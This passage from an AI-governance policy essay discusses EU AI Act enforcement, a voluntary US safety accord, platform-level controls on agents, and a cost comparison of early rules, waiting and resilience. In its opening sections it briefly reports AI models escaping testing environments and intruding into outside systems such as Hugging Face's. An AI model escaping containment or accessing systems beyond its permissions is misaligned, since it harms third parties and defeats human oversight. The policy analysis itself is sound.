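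The laboratory intrusions became the first big test of these powers. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said, without naming the companies, that the first round of such requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

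The Act's exemption for research creates a legal difficulty. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to companies that place general-purpose models or AI systems on the EU market, or that put AI systems into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing inside a laboratory. But people familiar with the Commission's plans believe the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

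A practical argument supports the Commission's side. Hugging Face and the other organisations weren't taking part in anybody's research, and an attack on their systems affected them the same way whether or not the model was on sale. But this argument concerns what the law should cover, and the exemption may still apply. If it does, the Act's trigger comes too late for this kind of harm, and legislators would have to add duties that start before release.

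The Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

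### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The US government chose dates that are not legally binding. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

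The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies promised to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish plans for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

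These commitments cover internal controls, so they have the advantage of applying before mass adoption. But they place no obligation on a seventh developer with an equally capable model, or on an employer that gives an agent reckless permissions. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

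Lawsuits may fill some of the gap. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion argue that the company can't excuse itself by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Liability doesn't require a forecast of adoption, because harm triggers it. But compensation comes only after the harm, and only if the injured party can identify a responsible company that is able to pay.

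### Browsers, app stores and operating systems

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's design also regulates behaviour. A browser that requires consent before every payment can restrain an agent more effectively than a written rule if nobody checks compliance with the rule.

The companies that make browsers, app stores and operating systems could therefore be useful points of control. An app store could refuse agents that keep no record of their actions. An operating system could give each agent its own identity, limit which files it opens and provide one button that stops it. A browser could separate a website's own text from strangers' comments, as in Iqbal's experiment. Regulators could supervise a handful of such companies more easily than the developers of thousands of connector servers. The controls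 would also reach users in the same updates as the agents, so this approach works especially well when integration is fast.

The controls would still miss a lot. A programmer can install a terminal agent without an app store, and some agents run in a browser on the developer's own servers. An attacker would use a system without the controls.

Several of these companies also sell agents, which creates a competition problem. Google, for example, makes both the Chrome browser and Gemini. A browser maker could require extra approvals for rival agents and justify them on security grounds. As in the earlier delegation example, the extra approvals could make a rival's agent not worth using even if both agents ran equally good models. The browser maker would gain a further advantage by making its own agent the default, as the search engine experiment suggests.

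The company that controls the host doesn't always have the leading agent, since Claude Code overtook GitHub's own Copilot. But GitHub allowed rival agents, and other hosts may not.

Regulators could reduce the danger by writing the security requirements themselves and making host companies apply them equally to their own agents. Rejected developers would need published reasons and a quick appeal. Requiring hosts to admit every agent would go too far, because each new agent with access to a user's accounts gives attackers another way in.

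### Acting early, waiting or building resilience

The main reason to regulate early is that laws take time to work. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) simulates a society trying to catch up with AI. In the simulation, starting regulation a year earlier reduced the social burden by 64.2%, compared with 30.3% for more efficient enforcement. The turning point is twice as sensitive to the starting date as to the length of the rollout. That ratio follows if the turning point falls halfway through the rollout. For example, a four-year rollout that starts in 2027 is half complete in 2029. Starting a year earlier moves the halfway point to 2028, while shortening the rollout by a year moves it to mid-2028.

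This illustrates how delays add up, but real regulation may behave differently. Starting early also helps only if the rule is good.

The best argument for waiting is that early rules often become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in a report from a congressional AI task force. The missing EU standards show a related problem, since legislators set a date before anyone had worked out how companies could comply. Waiting is most useful when somebody collects evidence in the meantime, for example through incident reports and staged releases, because otherwise regulators will know little more in two years than they do now.

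Governments can also prepare for failures that rules don't prevent. Bengio and colleagues call this *societal resilience*, and their examples include stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. For agents, it would also include tested backups, ways to reverse payments and staff who can take over when an agent is switched off. Much of this would be useful whether agents spread next year or in ten years.

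A small example shows when resilience is the best choice. The invented costs below combine the expense of each policy, the benefits it delays and the harm that still occurs.

| Policy | Cost if integration is slow | Cost if integration is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 30 | 40 |
| Wait for evidence | 0 | 100 |
| Build resilience | 15 | 45 |

If fast integration has probability π, the expected loss is 100π from waiting and 15 + 30π from resilience. Resilience has a lower expected loss than waiting when π is above about 21%, and a lower one than strict rules when π is below 75%. A government that can't say which speed is more likely should choose resilience in this example.

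The best policy depends on how much harm resilience prevents. If resilience had a cost of 75 under fast integration instead of 45, it would never be the best option. Waiting would be best up to a one-third probability of fast integration, and strict rules would be best above that. Governments can also combine the three policies, for instance by building resilience now and writing permission rules that take effect later.

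Resilience helps least against irreparable harm, such as deaths from an attack on a hospital's computers. A single capable user might cause such harm however quickly or slowly agents are integrated into workflows. If waiting could lead to a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, and the other losses from waiting and from strict rules stayed the same, strict rules would have a lower expected loss than waiting once the chance of that larger loss exceeded about 3%.
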